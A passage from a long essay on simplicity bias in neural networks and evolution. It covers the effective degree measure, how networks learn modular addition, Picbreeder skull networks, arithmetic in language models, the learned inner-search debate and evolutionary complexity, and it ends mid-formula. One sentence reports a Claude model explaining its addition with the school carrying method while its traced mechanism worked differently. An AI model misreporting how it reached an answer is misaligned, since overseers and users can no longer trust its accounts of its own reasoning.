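Across many variations of the two tasks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Adding noise to the colour made the networks stop using it sooner, and adding more patterns to memorise delayed the switch away from shape. The formula predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because they could use both features for a while.

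The prediction depends partly on the networks themselves, because the team estimated $L$ by training the same kind of network on a single feature and adding up the extra errors it made before it had learned that feature. A rule therefore counts as "simple" if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly the networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they choose, but it doesn't show that they prefer short programs. The networks were also small and the images only 32 pixels across, because estimating complexity this way takes a lot of computation.

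If larger networks behave in the same way, the simplest adequate function becomes more complicated as the data grow. A fact that takes 50 bits to store is worth storing once it has saved 50 bits in correcting predictions. A text of trillions of words would contain an enormous number of facts worth storing, such as the usual colour of tyres, so even a perfect compressor would produce a very large model. The size of a language model is therefore poor evidence that training missed something simpler.

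Marty and colleagues add that earlier training on other data can make a complex rule easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of what the rule requires. A rule can therefore be simple for one network and complex for another with the same architecture.

### Simple in which language

The dependence on the learner is part of a more general objection, that a function's simplicity depends on how it is described. A network that receives a number as binary digits can detect whether the number is even with a single weight. If the network receives the same number as a position on a scale, the answer changes from each whole number to the next, which makes evenness one of the most complex functions by the frequency measure.

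Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that the choice of programming language matters little. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so a sequence's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the translator's length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, answers that this length has no upper limit. For any particular sequence, we can choose two languages that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

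Sterkenburg also points out that every computable prediction method prefers simplicity in some language, because one can define a language that assigns the shortest descriptions to whatever the method gives a high probability. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a measure of simplicity.

Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who suggest a link between their results and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg accepts that the networks behave as if guided by something like a popular compression algorithm, and thinks this may be significant. But in Sterkenburg's view, treating that algorithm as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity explains nothing further. The useful question is which kinds of data suit this preference.

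The objection refutes the universal claim but does not invalidate the experiments. The researchers chose their measures without reference to the networks, several measures gave similar results, and some architectures failed the test. The experiments establish a preference for smooth or repetitive functions.

Low Lempel-Ziv complexity is a narrower property than having a short program. A short program generates the centre column of Rule 30, but a Lempel-Ziv measure would rate the column as complex because it looks random. In the experiments with random weights, every common function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a function like Rule 30's would be rare despite its short program. If a short algorithm for intelligence exists and its behaviour looks irregular, a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity would not help training find it.

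A better measure of simplicity would make such questions easier to test. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measure should apply to any task and architecture, be possible to calculate for large trained networks, and be something that training can optimise. It argues that earlier measures each meet only some of these requirements. Description length, for instance, is general but hard to calculate.

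Their own proposal, the effective degree, is meant to meet all three. It follows the network's output along a straight line between two data points, such as a gradual blend of two photographs, and fits a polynomial to it. A nearly straight output needs only low powers, while a wiggly one needs high powers. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the polynomial term of degree $k$, the effective degree is

$$\sum_k |c_k|\,k,$$

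averaged over many pairs of points. For text, the line runs between the numerical codes that the network assigns to words.

The team trained image classifiers under 27 different settings. Networks with a lower effective degree had a smaller gap between their accuracy on training images and on new ones, and effective degree tracked this gap better than the other measures the team tried. Networks with larger total weights also tended to have smaller gaps, so the size of a trained network's weights is evidently a poor guide to the simplicity of its function. This is compatible with Musat's theorem, which concerns the smallest weights that could compute each function rather than the weights that training happened to reach.

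Zhang and colleagues then added the effective degree to the loss, so that training directly favoured simpler functions. Accuracy on one set of small photographs rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with one training recipe and by less, from 74.4% to 75.0%, with a stronger one. Ordinary training had therefore stopped at functions that were more complicated, by this measure, than they needed to be.

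The effective degree still measures smoothness between data points, and it can fail when a simple feature is easy to use but unreliable. Colour was such a feature in Marty and colleagues' first task, and a stronger push for simplicity could keep a network relying on colour for longer.

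## What trained networks contain when they are taken apart

A network that has learned a simple function may still compute it in a complicated way. To find out how a trained network computes a function, researchers trace what each part does with the numbers that pass through it. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock.

### Adding by rotation

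Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and to subtract 113 whenever the sum was 113 or more. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed move from memorising to solving the general problem "grokking".

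After grokking, the network adds by rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and outputs the number at the resulting angle. For example, the correct answer to 70 + 60 is 130 − 113 = 17. On one of the network's circles, each unit is 14/113 of a turn, so 70 lies at 980/113 of a turn, or 76/113 after removing whole turns. Similarly, 60 lies at 49/113. The two angles add up to 125/113, which is the same position as 12/113, where 17 lies.

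The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. If $w$ is the angle for one unit, it adds the angles for $a$ and $b$ using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the circle above, 9 and 25 lie only 1/113 of a turn from the correct answer, 17, so they score 0.998 against its 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 while 9 and 25 score about 1.4.

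Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. Replacing its final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its previous value, so the rest of what the network was doing evidently didn't help.

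The core of the method is short. Choosing five circles from the 56 possible ones takes about 22 bits, plus a fixed recipe for using them, whereas a table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits. The network spreads the method over more than 200,000 weights. As with Massalin's machine code, the shortest method depends on the machine. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, but that rule relies on a machine that has the order of the numbers built in. A network that starts with 113 unrelated symbols, and works by multiplying and adding fractions, has to build the order first.

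The training records also show how the network reached this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues recalculated the loss at each stage, first with only the five frequencies kept and then with only those five removed. Both losses changed steadily long before accuracy on unseen pairs did. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the rotation mechanism alongside them. Weight decay finally removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped during this last phase. Partial progress lowered the quantity that training was minimising even while test accuracy stayed flat, so the search differed from the silent lock, where nothing happens until every part is right, despite the similar plateau and jump.

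### More than one way to add

A different network can learn another method from the same data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention layers, which can multiply signals together, and learned the rotation method, which they call the clock. They fixed the other's attention at a constant, which made multiplying inputs difficult, and it learned a method they call the pizza.

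The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, measured clockwise from the top. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Like 10 and 3, 6 and 7 sum to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. It can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

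This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock face, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensated by running several imperfect copies of the method on different circles. With one circle left in place it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Changing the width of a network or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks learned neither method and arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

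So the data and the function were the same, and the architecture determined the mechanism by making some operations easier than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are nevertheless versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders on division by 3, 4 and 5 identify any whole number below 60. Each circle likewise narrows the answer roughly to several possibilities, and together the circles leave only one. Whether the networks found one algorithm or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

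A network may also look complicated only because nobody has yet found the right way to describe it. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found every frequency mixed together. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The equivalent tool for multiplication shows that only a few frequencies matter and that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1.

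Networks can also learn rotation when they receive numbers as pictures rather than symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of sums also grokked, and combined its inputs using the same trigonometric identities.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Modular addition is an unusually regular problem, and the networks trained on it had to handle inputs they had never seen. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a case without that requirement. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one bred by people and one trained by gradient descent.

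The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returned a colour. A visitor looked at 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made the next 15 by mutating the parents' networks. The networks started very small, and the site occasionally added a unit or a connection. Visitors had no set target and could start from any picture that others had published.

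Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel. The two skulls look identical. Because the only inputs are positions, the activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how each network builds up its skull.

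In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Particular units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose or the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The gradient-trained network contains far more, many of them irregular patches that look nothing like a skull. Its symmetry appears only at the output layer, so it effectively draws the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues call such a mechanism fractured, because it does one job in several unconnected places, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

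They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth wider or closed one eye, and the result was still recognisably a skull. In the gradient-trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and also published the complete set.

The case of modular multiplication suggests that the gradient-trained network might look tidy in some other description. Two tests by Kumar and colleagues make this unlikely, though nobody can rule out every possible description. They regrouped the activity into its main directions of variation, a standard alternative, and still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone displays the hidden units. The bred skull still varied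 in meaningful ways, but the gradient-trained one did not.

It is also a toy problem, in which each network draws one small picture. The training data contained no winking skulls, so nothing in training favoured weights that make winking easy. Kumar and colleagues accept that the most compressed network for a skull might not have a weight that controls the eye. The weight-change test therefore measures how easily a network can be adapted, which is related to how short its description is, but not the same thing. The duplicated halves are better evidence of unnecessary length, since a network that drew one half and reflected it, with small corrections, would need less information.

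Another difficulty is that people chose the parents. People like symmetry, and in the skull's ancestry it appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The skull is also one famous success from a site whose surviving records contain 9,758 published images. The comparison therefore doesn't show that evolution finds simpler mechanisms than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who used the same evolutionary method with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Aiming directly at a target seems to matter more than the choice between mutation and gradients.

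Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder, replacing its human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The models chose parents from 15 pictures, as people had, and published one after 20 generations. They produced recognisable objects, but people's pictures were more varied and sharper. People had reached a picture of a car through a face, an eye and a frog, whereas the models moved in smaller steps, from a car seat to a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. The choosers clearly affect what such a search finds. Earle and colleagues measured the pictures and their family trees rather than the networks' inner structure, so it is still unknown whether tidy wiring depends on human taste.

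### What it takes to reach an orderly mechanism

If gradient descent can reach an orderly skull network, how much search does that take? In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, gave it new weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some symmetrical patterns came back, but only with suitable training settings. They then tried to find good wiring without copying it. They started with a fully connected network and repeatedly removed units whose activity closely resembled that of another unit in the same layer, retraining the rest each time. For the skull, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its parts clearer and more symmetrical.

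Three standard ways of removing weights left no comparable order, even in networks of similar size, so which weights remain matters more than how many. Depth also mattered, since the network that drew the skull had an orderly structure with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. Nor did that structure appear when one network had to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

Their scores for orderliness are weaker evidence than the pictures of the hidden units. They changed each nonzero weight by a fixed amount and had an AI model compare the picture before and after. According to the main text, a "yes" means the picture still shows the same object, but a "yes" to the printed prompt would mean the picture has changed in a meaningful way. Even under the main text's definition, a weight that does almost nothing would raise a network's score. The standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures, and the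 new method with the best optimiser scored 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24. The highest scores, 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57, appear to belong to the bred originals. If so, the pruned networks scored less than half as high as the originals.

Do and colleagues explain the narrow range by counting solutions. A wide, deep network can spread a calculation over its spare units in an enormous number of ways, and only a tiny share of them keep each part of the job in one place. Extra room makes these orderly solutions rarer, as in the earlier example of long programs outnumbering short ones. In a small test with patterns made of three kinds of stripe, they were most common at a width of six units and became rarer in wider networks. The calculation doesn't support the further claim by Do and colleagues that, at the best size, training has practically no other kind of solution to find. It gives only an upper limit on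 the share of orderly solutions, and their own table puts it at 0.26% for three parts.

Instead of restricting the network, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the score. They trained a second network alongside the main one. Its job was to squeeze the main network's inner activity through a bottleneck of a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network's loss became

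$$\text{loss on the task} + \lambda \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Activity with a regular pattern is easier to reconstruct, so training now favoured regular mechanisms as well as right answers. The second network learned only from the activity it already reconstructed best, because otherwise it might have adapted to the irregular parts.

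On a picture of a butterfly, this produced more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary gradient descent, although not from every random starting point. Sheppard and colleagues then measured how long a transformer took to grok division modulo 97 when trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. They counted a run as grokked when it got at least 99% of the other half right, and ran each version eight times.

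| Added to the loss on the task | Median steps to grok | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| reward for regular attention patterns | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| both | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The table shows the fastest version of the method. With weight decay, the reward cut the median number of steps from 98,000 to 8,000. Other versions helped less, and one, used without weight decay, produced grokking in only one of eight runs.

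Gradient descent can find the general solution even with no penalty on the weights, but it can take over a million steps. This is because once a network has memorised its training problems, the loss on those problems hardly changes the weights any further. Adding a suitable term to the score speeds this up. Funes's small bonus for light cranes worked in a similar way, by deciding between designs that did the job equally well. An estimate of the search needed for a regular solution can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 if it ignores what the score rewards.

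The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps, because each step also has to train and use the second network. Sheppard and colleagues found the settings by trial and error, and the table doesn't count those trials. Their fastest version also reserves a position for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 divisions but not for language. They chose a task known to have a regular solution, and the same pressure could make a network worse on a task without one.

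### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, so training puts less pressure on it to find one clean method. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors traced how several language models did simple sums. They found a collection of units that each applied a partial rule, rather than a single addition algorithm. For example, a unit might respond when a number fell within a certain range and raise the scores of the answers that fitted. No rule was enough by itself, but together they usually produced the right answer.

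Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of parts estimated the answer as near 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the last digit together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

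Kumar and colleagues cite both studies as signs of fracture. The Claude result is weaker evidence of fracture than it looks. A rough size and a last digit together identify the answer, which is much the same principle as combining circles in modular addition. School arithmetic also treats the last digit separately. A fractured mechanism would duplicate the same job in different places, but Anthropic found the same last-digit parts at work in other contexts, such as predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

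A model trained on moves in the board game Othello is a clearer case of patchwork. It learned to keep track of the board from the moves alone. A 2024 analysis that Kumar and colleagues cite found that it did this with many narrow rules. A person would use one rule for flipping pieces anywhere on the board. One of the model's rules updated three particular squares only if the last move was at A4 and the squares B4 and C4 were occupied.

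Kumar and colleagues also give examples based only on a model's answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but in all three trials it got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two problems, although a single adding mechanism that received the wrong numbers could have produced the same error. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method or only more special rules, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

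In 2025, Keyon Vafa and co-authors devised a test of how well a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did this well. They then trained it further to output the force acting on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. Newton's law of gravity accounts for all the orbits, but the formulas they recovered were wrong and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

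Newton's law is very short, so the model evidently had not reduced its data to the shortest explanation, and its training task did not require it to. Astronomers could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits before anyone had a law of force. A process that scores only predictions of position does not favour a mechanism that would also be useful for calculating forces.

Results on newer models are mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found language models represent counts, colours and the days of the week in smooth, regular patterns. They also cite a 2026 study by Dong and co-authors in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may develop regular mechanisms for subjects with plenty of data and patchier ones where data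 are scarce. These studies don't test that idea directly, because the work on representations covers only a few well-covered topics and Dong's study measured only the model's behaviour.

If the suggestion is right, models' mechanisms should be patchiest at the frontier of knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues expected models to be clumsy there. A language model has since found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, so patchy mechanisms, if models have them, have not prevented major discoveries.

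### Stored rules or a search inside the network

An algorithm for general intelligence might work by search, considering many possible actions and choosing the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on AI safety, argued that training could produce such an algorithm because it is compact. A network could store a goal and a method for finding actions that achieve it, instead of storing what to do in every situation.

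*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, objects that this argument considers only program length. People like short programs because programmers' time is expensive and computers' time is cheap. Gradient descent works under different constraints, which the essay illustrates with an imagined network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answers within those limits. A search would use up steps and memory that stored rules could use better, and the network has plenty of room for rules. For example, if evaluating one possible action took ten steps, the network could evaluate only five in succession.

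This is the same trade-off between length and time as in Levin search, with a tight limit on time and a loose one on length. The essay would lead us to expect partial rules like those Nikankin found. It allows for exceptions, such as random mazes, where there are no shortcuts to learn and a network may have to search. It also distinguishes search from control. A thermostat achieves a goal by responding to the current temperature, without comparing alternatives, and training might well produce more elaborate controllers of this kind.

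Commenters disagree partly about the word "search". The essay uses it only for methods that evaluate many candidates. One commenter uses it for any general method of solving problems, and points out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about smaller problems and analogies, and test few complete solutions directly. Under this broader definition, a limit on computation is an argument against brute force but not against general problem-solving.

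Another commenter defended the original argument by suggesting that if behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the possible weight settings, training from a random start is more likely to arrive at one of them, even though the loss doesn't measure length. The essay's author asked what the short description of GPT-3's 175 billion weights would be, and the commenter replied that "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes. The author also gave the counterexample of a model that is just a square grid of numbers that multiplies its input. Almost every setting of the grid gives a behaviour that has no description shorter than the grid itself.

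The experiments with random weights support the commenter on functions, at least for small networks of the usual kinds. But whether a network searches depends on its mechanism, and many mechanisms can compute the same function. Do and colleagues' count suggests that most of the weight settings that compute a given function in a wide network are untidy. Simple mechanisms can therefore take up very little of weight space even if simple functions take up much of it.

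Newer language models also weaken one of the essay's premises. The limit on computation applies to each word fragment, but a model that writes out intermediate steps can produce thousands of fragments before it answers. It can propose a solution, find a fault and try another. By the essay's reasoning, we should expect stored rules within each step and search across the steps.

The essay makes an exception for evolution, arguing that the genome's small size favours short descriptions in a way that training a network with billions of weights does not. One commenter doubts that this matters so much, because people would hardly have been as successful without the ability to search. The author thinks language and imitation explain more of that success, since they let people accumulate knowledge over generations.

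## What biological evolution shows

Evolution is the only process we know of that has produced human intelligence without a designed starting point. If optimising processes reliably find the simplest solution, living things should be about as simple as their functions allow. The best evidence comes from molecules, because researchers can list the shapes a small molecule could take and compare them with those found in nature.

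### Why simple shapes arise first

A genome contains instructions that physics and growth turn into a physical form, and many different genomes can produce the same form. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) compare random mutations to monkeys typing. On an ordinary typewriter, a monkey needs 1,000 correct keystrokes to type "01" 500 times. If the keys feed a computer that treats them as a program, 21 correct keystrokes can produce the same output. On a keyboard with $M$ keys, the chance of success rises from $1/M^{1000}$ to $1/M^{21}$.

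By the same reasoning, mutation should produce forms with short descriptions, such as symmetrical ones, much more often than irregular forms, even when the simpler forms are no fitter. The upper limit on a form's probability falls exponentially with its complexity, as it does for functions in networks with random weights.

Johnston and colleagues tested this in a simulation of protein complexes, which are clusters of proteins that stick together. Each genome described up to 16 kinds of square tile and which edges would bond. The tiles assembled into a flat shape, and fitness depended only on how close the shape came to having 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size, and only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. If all the shapes had been equally likely, they would have made up about one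 in 770,000. Every 16-tile shape was equally fit, so selection explains why the winners had 16 tiles, but their symmetry must have come from mutation.

Real proteins show a similar pattern. Among 34,287 complexes from a public archive, the most common arrangements are symmetrical and need few distinct kinds of contact surface.

The pattern also appears in RNA, a chain molecule that folds by bonding to itself. A strand of 30 units has about 3 million possible folding patterns. A database of natural RNA contained 40,554 sequences of that length, which folded into only 17,603 patterns, with a strong bias towards simple ones. Each pattern's frequency in nature correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For strands of 100 units, sorted into broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92. Software predicted the folds of both the natural and the random sequences, so the comparison depends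 partly on how accurate those predictions are.

This bias shortens the search for simple forms. In the tile simulation, the 17 symmetrical shapes each accounted for about 1.8% of outcomes on average, so finding a particular one would take about 57 runs, compared with 13 million if all shapes were equally likely. The other shapes shared the remaining 70%, an average of one run in 19 million each, so the bias makes most of them harder to find. Evolution can also settle on a simple solution even if a more complicated one would have worked better, because a common shape may take over a population before a rarer, fitter one has appeared.

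It is less clear how far the bias extends beyond molecules. Johnston and colleagues tried 5 million random settings of a yeast cell cycle model with 60 equations and 156 adjustable numbers. The natural rhythm of one key protein complex was the simplest they found and the most common. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that a program by Richard Dawkins draws from a few numerical genes, but warns that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. A review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), lists the bias as a general property of the relationship between genomes and forms.

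Johnston and colleagues expect the bias toward simplicity to be weak for complex traits that many genes affect. Human intelligence is such a trait, so the results on RNA are poor evidence that intelligence has a simple mechanism.

### How a pump gained a part it did not need

Cells also contain machinery that is more complicated than its job seems to require. According to the theory of constructive neutral evolution, parts can come to depend on each other without any benefit to the organism. One of the best-tested examples is a ring of proteins in the pump that moves protons across membranes to make compartments inside the cell acidic. Animals and most other organisms whose cells have nuclei build the ring from two kinds of protein. Fungi use three, and their pump fails if any is missing.

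Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, traced how this happened by reconstructing the ancestral proteins. They inferred the most probable ancestral sequences from 139 modern ones, then made the corresponding genes and put them into yeast that lacked its own versions. Yeast with a broken pump cannot grow when there is too much calcium, so growth showed whether an ancestral protein worked.

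Before the change, a single protein did the work that two do in fungi today. The reconstructed ancestor could replace either modern protein, and it partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both. Its gene duplicated at least 800 million years ago. The two copies were identical at first, so either could fill any of the ancestor's positions in a ring.

Each position in the ring requires particular contact surfaces. One copy lost a surface it needed to sit on one side of the ring's third protein. This did no harm, because the other copy could still sit there. The other copy then lost its ability to fill a different position, though the two losses may have happened in the opposite order. After both losses, the cell needed both copies to complete the ring.

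The two lines of descent contain 56 changes to the proteins, but single mutations reproduced most of the effect. When Finnigan and colleagues put one of these mutations into the ancestral protein, it could no longer do the first copy's job. A different mutation greatly reduced its ability to do the second copy's job. They found no new function in the three-protein ring, although they could have missed a small benefit outside their laboratory conditions. Joseph Thornton, a senior member of the team, said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012) that such machines came together by "tinkering, degradation, and good luck".

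Finnigan and colleagues knew of no other molecular machine whose history anyone had traced this way, so they could not say how common the process was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) has since reported at least eight independent duplications that seem to resemble the one in fungi. Published accounts differ on whether the ring has six, eight or ten members, but the argument depends only on how many kinds of protein the ring needs.

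*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes the general process. A cell happens to have some spare capacity, such as a duplicate gene. The spare makes a normally harmful mutation harmless, and that mutation may then spread by chance. Cells with the mutation need the spare, so selection preserves it. The process rarely reverses, because mutations that damage a part are much more common than mutations that restore it.

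This may explain some elaborate cell machinery. Yeast mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, use a 73-part machine to make a small set of proteins. Single-celled parasites called trypanosomes use a 126-part machine for much the same job. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider most such examples speculative. Some added complexity is also clearly useful. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, evolved from single units to pairs and then to groups of four. The pairing may have brought no advantage, but the groups of four could immediately bind oxygen cooperatively.

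### Why small populations tolerate useless parts

An unnecessary part still takes energy and materials to make, which should leave an organism with fewer offspring. But the number of offspring also depends on luck, and selection can remove the part only if the harm it does is large enough compared with the effect of luck, which is greater in small populations.

Suppose a useless part reduces an organism's expected number of offspring by one in 100,000. In a breeding population of 10,000, the standard formula for organisms with one copy of each gene makes the part about 90% as likely to spread through the whole population as a change with no effect. In a population of 100 million, it has practically no chance. A limit on energy can therefore push bacteria towards simpler machinery while having almost no effect on the same machinery in a large animal. This fits the observation by Muñoz-Gómez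 and colleagues that bacteria and similar organisms, which often have the largest populations, often have streamlined molecular machines.

Natural selection can act against large disadvantages in any population. It can therefore limit the size of an animal's brain, because a larger brain uses much more energy, but still fail to remove small inefficiencies in how the brain works. On this reasoning, a brain could be economical overall and still contain many parts that a simpler design would leave out.

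The evidence on symmetrical shapes is compatible with the evidence on the pump. When a structure first arises, mutation is more likely to produce a simple one. Once the structure is in place, mutation breaks connections more often than it improves them, and dependencies build up. In both cases, mutation determines which of several equally fit options evolves.

### A complex function in digital organisms

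A computer simulation of evolution can record every candidate tried, which the fossil record cannot. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

An organism earned extra computing time by performing any of nine logical functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they match. The organisms had only one logical instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five uses of it, along with other instructions that move data. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's computing time by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

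EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. These populations tried more genomes, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. Zero in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, still far below the original 46%. Without rewards for simpler functions, partial progress towards EQU earns nothing, so the score behaves much like the silent lock.

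No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. When the team removed the rewards for one or two of these functions at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. There were evidently many routes to it, and finding one required only some of the intermediate rewards.

In one population that the team examined in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. It depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The final step was a single mutation, but EQU also needed the mutation just before it, which had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. The search therefore reached a better candidate by passing through a much worse one.

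The original 50 populations tried about 610 million genomes in all, or 27 million for each population that succeeded. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of the ancestor's length. Nobody knows how many of these perform EQU, so we cannot calculate exactly how much the intermediate rewards reduced the search.

The evolved solutions were usually longer than necessary. They needed a median of 28 instructions for EQU, while a program written by the team needed 19, which had not been proved to be the minimum. The 28 is probably too low, because the team counted an instruction as necessary only if removing it alone stopped EQU from working, which misses instructions with a backup. The routes were also indirect. In principle 16 mutations could have produced EQU, but the successful populations took between 51 and 721 genetic changes.

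The software gave each organism a basic allowance of computing time in proportion to the length of its genome, which compensated for the extra work of copying a long one. The experiment therefore shows what evolution finds when a long genome puts an organism at little disadvantage. A real bacterium might face more pressure to keep its genome short.

### What the human genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is about 11 million times less than Nielsen's estimate of the information needed to describe the connections in an adult brain. This limit excludes the information in the living cell that reads the genome.

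The genome almost certainly contains much less information than it could hold. Selection has a detectable effect on less than 15% of it, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). That part could hold at most 930 million bits, and probably holds fewer, because different sequences can often do the same job. The rest may also contain useful information, spread so thinly that selection at any one site is too weak to detect.

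If most of the genome shows no sign of selection, space in it is not scarce. This weakens the argument, from the earlier debate about search inside networks, that the genome's small size pushes evolution towards short descriptions. The rate at which selection can fill the space may be a more important limit.

### How much selection can write in a generation

Hledík and colleagues measure information by how far selection narrows the possible results of evolution. If selection fixes the letters at $n$ sites and leaves the others to chance, repeated runs of evolution would produce the same letters at those sites, and the genome contains $2n$ bits. Weaker selection makes some letters more likely without fixing them and contributes a fraction of a bit per site.

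The limit depends on how much organisms differ in their success at reproducing. If $x_g$ is the share of the population with genome $g$, and $w_g$ is its expected number of offspring relative to the average, then the amount of selection is

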